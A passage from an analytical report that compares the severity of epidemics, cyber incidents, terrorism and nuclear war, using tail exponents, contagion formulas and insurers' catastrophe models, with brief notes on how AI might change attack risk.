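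*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) raises the second problem. The list has one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and about one every two years after 2000. Small epidemics are especially likely to be missing from the records of the early centuries. Corral also found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the same 72 epidemics as well as a power law does. A log-normal distribution can also have a very heavy tail, but its mean is always finite. The power-law exponent also depends on where the tail starts. Corral's fit starts at 33,000 deaths instead of 200,000 and gives an exponent of 0.34.

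World population has also grown. Scaled to today's population, the Black Death's toll would be about 2.7 billion. Corral questions this adjustment because it turns the 88,000 deaths in the Plague of Athens into 13 million, even though that epidemic struck one part of Greece rather than a fixed share of humanity.

### How often extreme epidemics happen

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger and more recent record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They defined intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and had figures for deaths and duration in 182 cases. The distribution of intensities had a tail exponent of 0.71 and seemed stable over the centuries. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so they estimated the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic separately for each 20-year period.

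They estimate that around 1918, an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu had about a 1.1% chance of happening each year, or once in 91 years. If epidemics start as often as they did between 2000 and 2019, one that intense would happen once in 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489. That range allows for errors of up to 50% in the historical records, but not for the possibility that past epidemics are a poor basis for estimating present risk.

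COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year when Marani and colleagues wrote, and they expect an epidemic of that intensity once in 59 years. Without lockdowns and other measures, the toll might have been eight times as high, as modelling for some countries suggested, and an epidemic that intense would be expected once in 209 years. A person who lives to 100 has a 38% chance of experiencing an epidemic of this higher intensity, or 76% if new diseases start to emerge three times as often.

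Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945 because medicine has changed since then, and they wanted to know how diseases behave when no vaccine or effective treatment stops them. Their forecasts therefore combine the recent frequency of epidemics with the sizes of epidemics from before modern medicine. This probably overstates the danger from treatable diseases, but it may be about right for a new pathogen in the months before a vaccine exists.

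### How an upper limit changes the mean

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite. But when α is below 1, the mean depends heavily on the maximum possible death toll. The table shows the mean for a Pareto law that runs from 1,000 deaths to a maximum.

| Maximum deaths | Mean if α = 0.7 | Mean if α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16,300 | 2,900 |
| 100 million | 71,500 | 2,990 |
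| 8 billion | 272,000 | 3,000 |
| No limit | Infinite | 3,000 |

With α at 0.7, raising the limit on deaths per event from 1 million to 8 billion makes the mean 17 times as large, but half of all events still kill fewer than about 2,700 people. Assuming that quarantine would always stop an epidemic at 100 million deaths gives about a quarter of the mean that results from assuming no limit except extinction, and the historical record can't show which assumption is right. With α at 1.5, the two assumptions give nearly the same mean.

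Cirillo and Taleb capped deaths per epidemic at the world population, then 7.7 billion, and estimated a mean of 7 million deaths, compared with 4.9 million in the record. Corral's log-normal distribution has a finite mean without any cap. With the values Corral fitted, that mean is about 26 million deaths, but more than half of it comes from epidemics that kill more people than exist. Excluding those leaves about 11 million. Both distributions imply that the historical average is too low, which makes the choice between them less important.

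### Data breaches

Early work on cyber losses counted stolen records because few victims disclosed costs. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, and found a tail exponent of about 0.7 for incidents involving data on more than 70,000 people. With an exponent this low, the total number of stolen records grows faster than time, so cybercrime can seem to be getting worse even when the frequency and size distribution of incidents haven't changed. A period ten times as long would yield about 25 times as many stolen records, because it has more chances to include an enormous theft.

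*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) analysed 2,253 American data breaches from a ten-year period and found no increase in size or frequency, despite reports of a growing crisis. The average size seemed to rise after 2013, but only because of a few huge cases. The largest breach, the theft of 130 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems, dated from 2009. A log-normal distribution fitted the sizes best.

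*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) reaches a different conclusion about breach size. It covers breaches worldwide, but only those above 50,000 records, and estimates that the tail exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. It also finds a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which was growing as companies stored more data. In a simpler version of the model, with the maximum fixed at 152 million records, the average large breach is 3.1 million records. A maximum ten times higher would raise the average to about 10.6 million.

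The number of stolen records is a poor measure of severity, however. Edwards and colleagues used two published methods to convert their three-year forecast into money and got totals ranging from $4 billion to $179 billion.

### Losses in money

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) covers incidents from 2008 to 2020. About 5% of the losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. The share falls by a factor of about 3.6 between $10 million and $100 million and about 8 between $100 million and $1 billion, which correspond to power-law exponents of about 0.55 and 0.92. The tail is very heavy, but it seems to thin faster at larger sizes, as a log-normal tail would. So few losses exceed $1 billion that a handful of new ones could change this pattern.

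In the cyber risk chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues found a median direct loss of about $0.4 million per incident. Their widely quoted estimate of extreme losses covers the largest loss that any one firm in a country would suffer in a year. For 2021, they estimated this at $141 million in a typical year and $2.5 billion once in ten years. The once-in-ten-years figure was $536 million in 2017. These estimates include only direct losses to a single firm, so they are of little use for estimating the losses from an attack that hits thousands of firms together.

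*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often catastrophic cyber attacks and failures happen. Researchers had counted only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, six of them in the last decade, which was too few to test whether their sizes follow a power law. Henderson and colleagues therefore used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller incidents with more than one victim. They found over 150 and ranked them by number of victims, because the claims didn't reveal full economic losses. The sizes plausibly followed a power law in which an event ten times larger is five to seven times less likely. They estimated that an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion should happen about once in 206 years.

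The same power law implies an event costing $10 billion to $25 billion every 30 to 40 years, which roughly fits experience. The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, according to the insurer Parametrix, and an attack on Change Healthcare cost its owner about $3 billion. But the 206-year figure is extrapolated from five years of claims, and incidents with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost.

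| Data | Measure of size | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics since 429 BC (Cirillo and Taleb) | Deaths | 0.62 |
| Same epidemics, lower starting point (Corral) | Deaths | 0.34 |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 (Marani and colleagues) | Deaths per year as a share of population | 0.71 |
| Data thefts and leaks, 2000–2008 (Maillart and Sornette) | People's records | 0.7 |
| Large data breaches, 2007–2015 (Wheatley and colleagues) | Records | 0.57, falling to 0.37 |
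| Incidents with several victims, 2020–2024 (Henderson and colleagues) | Victims | 0.70 to 0.85 |

Similar exponents don't make epidemics and cyber incidents equally severe. An exponent describes how sizes compare within one kind of event, so the exponent for epidemics would be the same if every epidemic had killed a thousandth as many people. At the official US value of $14.2 million per life, the once-in-206-years cyber event is equivalent to at most 17,600 deaths. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people in a year is over 140 times as severe, and Marani and colleagues expect such an epidemic more than three times as often as the cyber event. The cyber event would be more severe only if a life were valued at less than $100,000. The comparison leaves out both deaths from cyberattacks and the economic cost of epidemics.

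### What is missing from the cyber record

Companies often don't disclose cyber incidents. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys in which 60% to 89% of security incidents went unreported. Even reported incidents often lack a known loss. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with over 132,000 incidents and kept fewer than 3% after removing those without a known loss or full details of the company.

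If the hidden incidents are mostly small, the estimated average loss per incident is too high, but the estimated tail may be roughly right. If companies also hide large losses, or report only part of them, the estimated tail is wrong too. Barbosa and colleagues found that in about 90% of cases, a company's stock market value fell by more than the reported direct loss after an incident.

The record is also short. An event that happens on average once in 206 years has about a 14% chance of appearing in 30 years of data, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the estimate is right. Epidemic records cover centuries but describe a world without air travel or intensive care. Cyber records, though recent, cover computer systems that companies replace every few years.

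### Terrorist attacks and rarer weapons

Records of terrorism are more useful in one respect, because they cover deliberate attacks on people. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young examined more than 19,900 attacks in 187 countries between 1968 and 2004 and found that their severity followed a power law. The pattern also held for attacks with a single type of weapon and for attacks in major industrialised countries. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), which they wrote with Gleditsch, argued that the worst attacks belong to the same distribution as attacks that kill one or two people, although many people had assumed they were outliers.

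If so, analysts can estimate the chance of a very large attack from the many small ones. Clauset and Woodard (2014) defend this approach in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, but find the regularity puzzling. An attack like that of 11 September 2001 depends on many details of planning and on luck, and nobody has fully explained why the sizes of thousands of unrelated attacks form a smooth curve. Without an explanation, it is hard to know whether the curve would still hold if terrorists could get different weapons.

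Nobody can fit a comparable curve for nuclear attacks, because there have been only two, both by the same country in the same week of 1945. The standard error of an estimated tail exponent is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of events, so an estimate of 0.7 from two events has an error of about 0.5. The true value could easily be 0.4, which would make the mean infinite, or 1.1, which would make it finite. Chemical attacks are more numerous, but they include battlefield use by armies, poisonings of individuals and a very small number of attacks on crowds, such as the one in Tokyo. There is little reason to expect one distribution to describe them all.

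### From past events to AI-assisted attacks

Most recorded cyber incidents are crimes for profit, and thieves have little reason to destroy the payment systems they steal through. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this biases estimates of extreme losses, and that a longer record of thefts would not fix the bias. Suppose one attack in 1,000 comes from someone who sets out to do as much damage as possible and does more than any thief. Those attacks then cause all of the worst 0.1% of losses, and data on thefts can't be used to estimate how large those losses are. NotPetya, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, supports the argument because it destroyed data instead of collecting ransoms.

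The record is more useful if AI mainly helps existing criminals carry out more attacks of the same kind. If AI doubled the number of incidents without changing their sizes, expected harm would double. With α at 0.7, the loss that a country suffers once in ten years would rise more, by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. That would raise it from the $2.5 billion that Barbosa and colleagues estimated to $6.7 billion.

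AI may also change how cyber losses are distributed by size. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, another IMF publication, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make simultaneous, related incidents more likely, because attackers can find a flaw in widely used software and exploit it in many places before anyone repairs it. If 100 separate losses of $5 million became one event of $500 million, the total would be the same but the tail would be heavier. A curve fitted to the years before 2025 would then underestimate large events, even if it had fitted those years perfectly.

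For biological attacks, the historical record can inform only h in the formula N × P × h. Natural epidemics show how many people a pathogen can kill once it is spreading, but not how many people will attempt an attack or how many will succeed. They may also be a poor guide to h, because an attacker can choose the pathogen and release it in several cities at once, while a natural outbreak usually starts in one place with whatever pathogen has reached humans.

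## Harm that spreads by itself and harm with a physical limit

Epidemics vary so much in size because each infected person can infect others. A harm is self-propagating if each case can cause further cases without more effort by the attacker. Contagious diseases and some malware spread this way. A chemical release, by contrast, injures only the people it reaches.

### How one case becomes many

Let R be the average number of new cases that each case causes. One case causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is

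1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

which is 2 cases when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. These are averages, and most introductions end sooner while a few last much longer.

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit and the outbreak can grow until it runs short of people to infect. It may still die out early by chance. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the probability of this as 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of people infected at the start. When R is 2, an outbreak that starts with one infected traveller has a 1 in 2 chance of dying out early, and one that starts with five has a 1 in 32 chance.

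If the outbreak does take off, the share of the population that it eventually infects, z, satisfies

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

This holds because the chance of escaping infection must equal the share of people who were never infected, 1 − z. By the end of the outbreak, each person has faced an average of Rz potentially infecting contacts, and the chance of having had none is exp(−Rz). The table applies both formulas to a city of 10 million people with one initial case.

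| R | Chance that the outbreak takes off | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 on average |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 on average |
| 1.1 | 9% | 1.8 million if it takes off |
| 1.5 | 33% | 5.8 million if it takes off |
| 2 | 50% | 8.0 million if it takes off |
| 3 | 67% | 9.4 million if it takes off |

An outbreak averages ten cases when R is 0.9, but has a 1 in 11 chance of reaching nearly 2 million when R is 1.1. An official who can't tell whether a new pathogen's R is above or below 1 can't estimate even roughly how severe the outbreak would be.

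The second formula makes strong assumptions. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) lists a large population, equal susceptibility, and transmission to people chosen at random. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) adds that almost everyone must be susceptible at the start. If a share v of the population is already immune, no large epidemic can happen when R(1 − v) is 1 or less, so when R is 2, immunity in half the population is enough to prevent one. The formula also assumes that people don't change their behaviour when they see others falling ill.

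Real outbreaks can therefore end up far smaller than their initial R suggests. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* reviews 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The median initial R was 2, enough to infect 80% of a susceptible population. Yet the median outbreak had four cases and one death, and the largest had 134 cases. Many people were already vaccinated, and health workers isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts. A new pathogen with no vaccine would be harder to stop.

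A high R doesn't make a disease severe, either. In the same city, a disease with an R of 3 that kills 1 in 10,000 of the people it infects would cause about 940 deaths. One with an R of 1.5 that kills 1 in 100 would cause 58,000.

### Harm that runs out

For chemical and radiological releases, R is zero or close to it, although poison on a patient's clothes may injure a nurse. Wind and water can carry radioactive material a long way, but they also dilute it, and the material decays. The amount released and how widely it disperses limit how many people it can physically injure.

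Some biological agents have the same limit. Anthrax multiplies inside a victim but rarely passes between people, which is one reason the 2001 anthrax letters infected so few. A scale that gives "biological weapons" a single score groups agents whose harm is limited by the attacker's supply with agents that could spread widely from a few initial cases.

The limit may still be high, and it applies only to physical injury, not to the cost of evacuations or the number of frightened people who go to hospital. But it makes the worst case easier to estimate, because an analyst who knows roughly how much material an attacker has can rule out a death toll in the millions.

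### Malware that copies itself

A computer worm spreads by itself between machines with a flaw it can exploit, much as a pathogen spreads between susceptible people. Installing a patch works like vaccination. If each infected machine would infect 20 others, owners would have to patch 95% of the vulnerable machines to bring that number, R, down to 1.

The two best-known recent worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared in 2017. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 machines, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). GovAI estimates the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both used powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

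Estimates of NotPetya's cost differ more than tenfold, even though it is one of the most studied cyberattacks. Fortune (2017) reported an early estimate of $850 million from Cyence, a firm that measures cyber risk for insurers. That looks too low, since six of the largest corporate victims later put their own losses at about $2.3 billion in total. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* argues that the $10 billion figure has been hyped, and puts the harm to Ukraine, the intended target, at $560 million at most.

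Several things stopped the worms. Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw two months before WannaCry, so patched machines were much harder to infect. Machines running other software were safe. Companies also disconnected their networks, which protected the remaining machines but halted work. WannaCry itself contained an accidental "kill switch" that ended the attack after seven hours.

Both luck and defence therefore limited the damage. GovAI estimates that worst-case versions of the two attacks could plausibly have cost around $100 billion each. At the official US value of a life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, far fewer than in a major pandemic. A worm that infects most of the world's vulnerable machines can still be much less severe than a disease that infects a small share of people, because most machines can be replaced.

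AI could make patches less effective against worms. Older worms could only follow fixed instructions, so repairing one flaw could stop them, as Mogensen (2026) explains in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Papernot and his team built a worm that uses an AI model to work out a separate attack on each machine, so no single patch would stop it. It runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The researchers tested it only on an isolated network, but in October 2026 Anthropic warned that within months small AI models could be able to spread across vulnerable smart devices, according to Arntz (2026) in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

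### One nuclear detonation and a nuclear war

The yield of a nuclear weapon limits its blast and heat. *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack* (Charles Meade and Roger Molander, RAND, 2006) examines a 10-kiloton explosion at the Port of Long Beach, California. About 60,000 people might die in the blast or soon afterwards from radiation. Fallout might contaminate 500 square kilometres, and two to three million people might need new homes. Early costs could exceed $1 trillion, compared with $50 billion to $100 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Adding the deaths, valued at $14.2 million each, brings the total to roughly $1.9 trillion.

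The port has relatively few residents, whereas a single bomb in the centre of a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people, according to Bunn and Roth (2017). The economic damage would also spread well beyond the blast. Meade and Molander expected all US ports would probably close or run at a much lower level, partly because insurers would stop covering them.

A paper published by the Federation of American Scientists rejects treating a terrorist bomb as a small version of nuclear war, because the rest of the country could still send help. In a nuclear war, one detonation can lead to another through retaliation, which resembles contagion. But the number of further detonations depends on leaders' decisions and how many warheads they have, so no fixed R describes it.

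Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war depend mostly on how the war changes the climate. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States. In the underlying scenarios, the bombs directly kill 27 million to 164 million people in the first war and 360 million in the second. Nearly all the other deaths are from hunger, because soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food. If people shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone after the smallest of these wars.

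Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, dispute this "nuclear winter". *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* simulates a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons. When the researchers placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got about the same cooling as earlier studies. But their simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes, nearly all of which stayed low enough for weather to remove it quickly, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

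The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. Those who expect famine point to smoke from forest fires in Canada and Australia that rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, while the Los Alamos team cites forest fires as evidence that major cooling is very unlikely. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) takes a position between the two. It finds that the effect on sunlight lasts about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations, and that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

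Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that most university and civilian government scientists predict severe cooling, while most scientists at the weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in keeping nuclear strategy credible. That interest is a reason to want outside checks on their work, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

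The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It doesn't settle the question or give a death toll. The answer changes the severity of the smallest India–Pakistan war about tenfold. The bombs would kill 27 million people, and in the famine scenario another 255 million would have no food by the end of the second year.

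### Speed, reversibility and defence

A harm's ability to spread, its speed, its permanence and the difficulty of stopping it vary independently, though people often assume they go together. HIV took decades to spread around the world, and WannaCry took hours. The formula for z does not include time, so two diseases with the same R infect the same share of people even if one takes ten times as long.

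A worm's damage is often reversible, though NotPetya's victims needed weeks to restore factories and other critical systems. A nuclear detonation doesn't copy itself as a worm does, but it causes irreversible harm within seconds by killing people.

Defence changes R. The smallpox outbreaks stayed small because a vaccine and a public health service already existed, so a severity score for smallpox in a country without either would need to be much higher. Slow spread helps defenders only if they can use the extra time. In GovAI's survey, the median expert thought giving defenders a powerful AI model four months before its public release would reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted four months was long enough. After a nuclear explosion, officials can still save lives by mapping the fallout and telling people where it is safe to go.

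### Typical, worst plausible or worst possible

The median smallpox outbreak killed one person, but an outbreak in a population without immunity could kill millions, so the severity score for smallpox depends on which outbreak the analyst chooses. The table uses the official US value of a life and includes only the harms listed in it.

| Domain | Typical event | Worst plausible event | Worst possible event |
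|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious disease | $14 million: one death, as in the median smallpox outbreak | $11.9 trillion: the 840,000 deaths in the UK's pandemic scenario | No firm limit below the world's population |
| Cyber | $0.4 million: the median direct loss found by Barbosa and colleagues | $100 billion: GovAI's worst-case worm | Unknown |
| Chemical | Tens of millions: a few deaths | $14 billion, if the attack kills 1,000 people | Limited by the quantity released |
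| Nuclear | $1.9 trillion: one bomb at Long Beach | $1.9 trillion or more for one bomb | More than 5 billion deaths, if the highest famine estimates are right |

Nuclear weapons rank first by the typical event, because even one ordinary bomb is a catastrophe. Disease ranks first by the worst plausible event, even though the British figure covers only one country. Chemical attacks rank above cyberattacks by the typical event but below them by the worst plausible event. By the worst possible event, disease and nuclear war rank far above chemical attacks, but there is little evidence about which of the two is worse.

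The second column also depends on what counts as plausible, as scores in the UK register do. If an analyst considers a war between India and Pakistan plausible, its 27 million direct deaths alone put nuclear weapons back above the British pandemic. A single bomb is the more relevant case for an AI company worried about terrorists.

Scoring the typical event is a poor way to choose safeguards because it would give a dangerous pathogen almost no weight. Using the worst possible event has problems too, since the evidence for it is the weakest and its assumptions can be out of date. Many older studies of nuclear war assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than countries now have. The National Academies' largest scenario has 2,000, less than half the 4,400 assumed in the estimate of 5 billion deaths. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*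 reported that, at the launch of the National Academies study, its panel urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

The worst plausible event is the best of the three for setting thresholds, as long as "plausible" means the same in every domain. Analysts could define the worst plausible event as the size that only 1 in 100 successful attacks would exceed. The choice of cut-off matters much more for harms that spread than for harms with a physical limit. If sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7, close to several estimates for epidemics and cyber incidents, moving the cut-off from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 makes the event 27 times as large. If a chemical attack at the first cut-off kills 1,000 people and the available material could kill at most 2,000, the same move can at most double the toll.

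## Catastrophe models and insurance loss curves

Insurers have long estimated the annual loss they would exceed in only 1 year in 100, because they need enough money to pay every claim after a severe hurricane season. They use catastrophe models, which simulate disasters that haven't happened. Modellers now build such models for pandemics and cyberattacks too, so both risks could in principle be measured on one scale.

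### How a catastrophe model works

Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) describes the usual parts, which are easiest to follow for hurricanes.

1. The hazard part is a catalogue of simulated storms, each with a path, wind speeds and a yearly frequency.
2. The exposure part lists the buildings in the way, with their locations, materials and replacement costs.
3. The vulnerability part is a damage function. It converts the wind speed at each building into the share of its value that the storm destroys, perhaps 10% for a brick house and 40% for a mobile home.
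4. The financial part applies the insurance contracts. If a storm does $100,000 of damage to a house, and the policy has a $5,000 deductible and an $80,000 limit, the insurer pays $80,000.

In an epidemic model, the catalogue contains outbreaks, the exposure is the population, and death rates replace the damage function. In a cyber model, the exposure is a list of companies and the software and services they depend on.

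Running every event through all four parts gives a loss for each event. As Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* explains, modellers then sort the losses from largest to smallest to draw an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability that losses exceed any given size. The average annual loss is the expected harm per year from the whole catalogue. Losses have a 1 in N chance of reaching the 1-in-N-year loss in any one year. A 1-in-100-year loss can happen two years running, and it has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years.

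### Ranking by the average and by the tail

Suppose Peril A has a 50% chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss and a 2% chance of causing a $50 billion loss. Its average annual loss is $2.5 billion plus $1 billion, or $3.5 billion. Peril B has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $2 trillion loss and otherwise causes no loss, so its average annual loss is $2 billion.

| Measure | Peril A | Peril B |
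|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $3.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 1-in-10-year loss | $5 billion | $0 |
| 1-in-100-year loss | $50 billion | $0 |
| 1-in-1,000-year loss | $50 billion | $2 trillion |

A has the higher average loss, but B's loss in the extreme tail is 40 times as large as A's. European Union law requires insurers to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, a measure that leaves out B because its estimated frequency is only 0.1% a year. The ranking by average is also sensitive to errors in that estimate. If B's true frequency is 0.2%, its average loss doubles to $4 billion and exceeds A's, but a century of records would probably contain no case of B at either frequency.

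The financial part of the model can change the comparison even more. If insurers pay at most $20 billion for any one event, A's average insured loss is $2.9 billion and B's is $20 million. A's average is then 145 times B's, although the uncapped averages differ by less than a factor of two.

Average annual losses from different perils can be added together, but 1-in-N-year losses can't. The 1-in-1,000-year losses of perils A and B add up to $2.05 trillion, yet if the perils are independent, the chance of losing that much in one year is only 1 in 50,000.

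### Simulated pandemics

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated millions of outbreaks in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They drew each outbreak's characteristics from probability distributions and modelled its spread through the world's population, accounting for travel, medical care and public health measures. The resulting catalogue covers 100,000 simulated years, each a possible version of next year. The table gives their results for influenza and new coronaviruses.

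| Yearly chance | Deaths at or above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 20 | 5.6 million |
| 1 in 50 | 35 million |
| 1 in 100 | 68 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 220 million |

The simulated outbreaks cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, about two thirds of them from influenza. The worst year in ten has 1,400 deaths, and the worst year in twenty has 4,000 times as many. The 1.4% of outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of all deaths.

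The curve flattens at longer return periods. The 1-in-1,000-year toll is about three times the 1-in-100-year toll, whereas a power law with an exponent of 0.7 would make it 27 times as large. In the simulations, outbreaks end when too few people are left to infect or when public health measures work, and a power law doesn't include these limits. But Madhav and colleagues warn that nobody knows how people would behave in a pandemic of that size. Governments might impose mass quarantines and do better than in the simulations, or societies might collapse. The published range for the 1-in-1,000-year toll, 190 million to 300 million, reflects only the chance involved in sampling simulated years, not this uncertainty about behavior.

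The catalogue leaves out bioterrorism and laboratory accidents, so it provides a baseline for natural pandemics but does not estimate how much risk AI might add. To include attacks, modellers would need to represent the abilities and strategies of terrorist groups.

In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) took a simpler approach, fitting an exceedance curve for influenza to past pandemics and to results from an insurance-industry model. They estimated an average of 720,000 deaths a year, less than half of Madhav and colleagues' figure for influenza, and assigned a dollar value to the deaths as well as to lost income. The total was about $500 billion a year, of which lost income would make up only $80 billion, based on earlier studies' estimates.

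That total equals Lukosiute and her co-authors' central estimate of yearly cybercrime damage, but this match depends on the value assigned to a life. Fan and colleagues gave deaths a lower value in poorer countries, and their totals imply an average of roughly $580,000 per death. At the official US value of $14.2 million, the deaths alone would come to about $10 trillion a year, 20 times the cybercrime estimate. If an analyst counts only lost income, cybercrime is about six times as costly as pandemic influenza.

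### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank used a pandemic model to raise money for poor countries by selling catastrophe bonds. Buyers of these bonds receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated the risk. Artemis, a news site that covers such bonds, reported that the riskier of the two classes, Class B, had a 9.44% chance of a payout and an expected loss of 7.74% of the money invested. Class B paid interest of 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate, about 1.4 times the expected loss. The price of a catastrophe bond therefore overstates the modelled risk, because investors want an extra return for bearing it.

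COVID-19 caused a payout less than three years after the sale. If the yearly figure of 9.44% was right, the chance of a payout that soon was about 1 in 4, so this one event is weak evidence of whether the model was accurate. The larger problem was the contract, which required an outbreak to pass tests of size, spread and growth. In early April 2020, AIR Worldwide found that COVID-19 was not yet growing fast enough. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) states that the virus met every condition on 17 April, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization had declared an emergency.

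The payout was $195.84 million. Class B investors lost everything, but the contract capped losses on the $225 million of safer Class A bonds at 16.67% for a coronavirus, according to Artemis. Class A investors therefore kept $187.5 million in a pandemic with about 26 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without it. That estimate comes from *Global health 2050*, a report by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*.

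Felix Stein of the University of Edinburgh told Gulf Times that even the largest possible payout would have been "too expensive, too slow and too small". Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, questioned in Insurance Journal (2020) why the bank needed the bonds when it had $29 billion in liquid assets. Another critic suggested linking payouts to the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency. That would have been faster, but investors might have demanded more interest if their money depended on officials' judgement. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* opposed renewing the bonds, and the facility closed in 2021.

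### Correlated cyber losses

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million cyber loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million in a typical year, and more than $200 million in fewer than 1 year in 500. Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies use the same cloud provider, and the only risk is a 1% yearly chance that the provider fails and each company loses $10 million. The average annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer now pays $10 billion in an average of 1 year out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

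A cyber model therefore has to record which companies share software, cloud services and suppliers. This information matters most for extreme events. ICMIF's *Refocusing the Lens*, which presents work by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, found that a company's industry and country matter less in such cases, because these events hit many companies at once, regardless of their differences.

AI adds another shared dependency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments use models from three providers, so one flaw could reach thousands of businesses at once. It also notes that most application developers keep a backup with a second provider. That should help in an outage, but it would do less against a weakness that all the leading models share.

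Guy Carpenter compared three commercial cyber models in 2023. Their estimates of the worldwide loss to insurers ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for a 1-in-200-year event, as Insurance Day reported, and from $5.5 billion to $23.4 billion for a 1-in-50-year event. The models agree more closely, in relative terms, about the rarer event, even though there is less evidence about it. This may be because they are accurate or because they share assumptions, and no event has yet been large enough to show which. A year later the highest 1-in-200-year estimate was $46 billion, 38% higher, according to Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*.

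The models may also all be missing multi-client targeted attacks. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's white paper *Multi-client targeted attacks*, written by insurers, brokers and modellers, calls these attacks the "missing link" of cyber catastrophe models.

### Lloyd's scenarios

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to estimate, in the same way, how much a cyberattack, a pandemic and other disasters would each reduce the world's economic output. Lloyd's (2023) put the loss from an attack on a major payments system at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. Its estimate for a pandemic is $13.6 trillion, almost four times as much.

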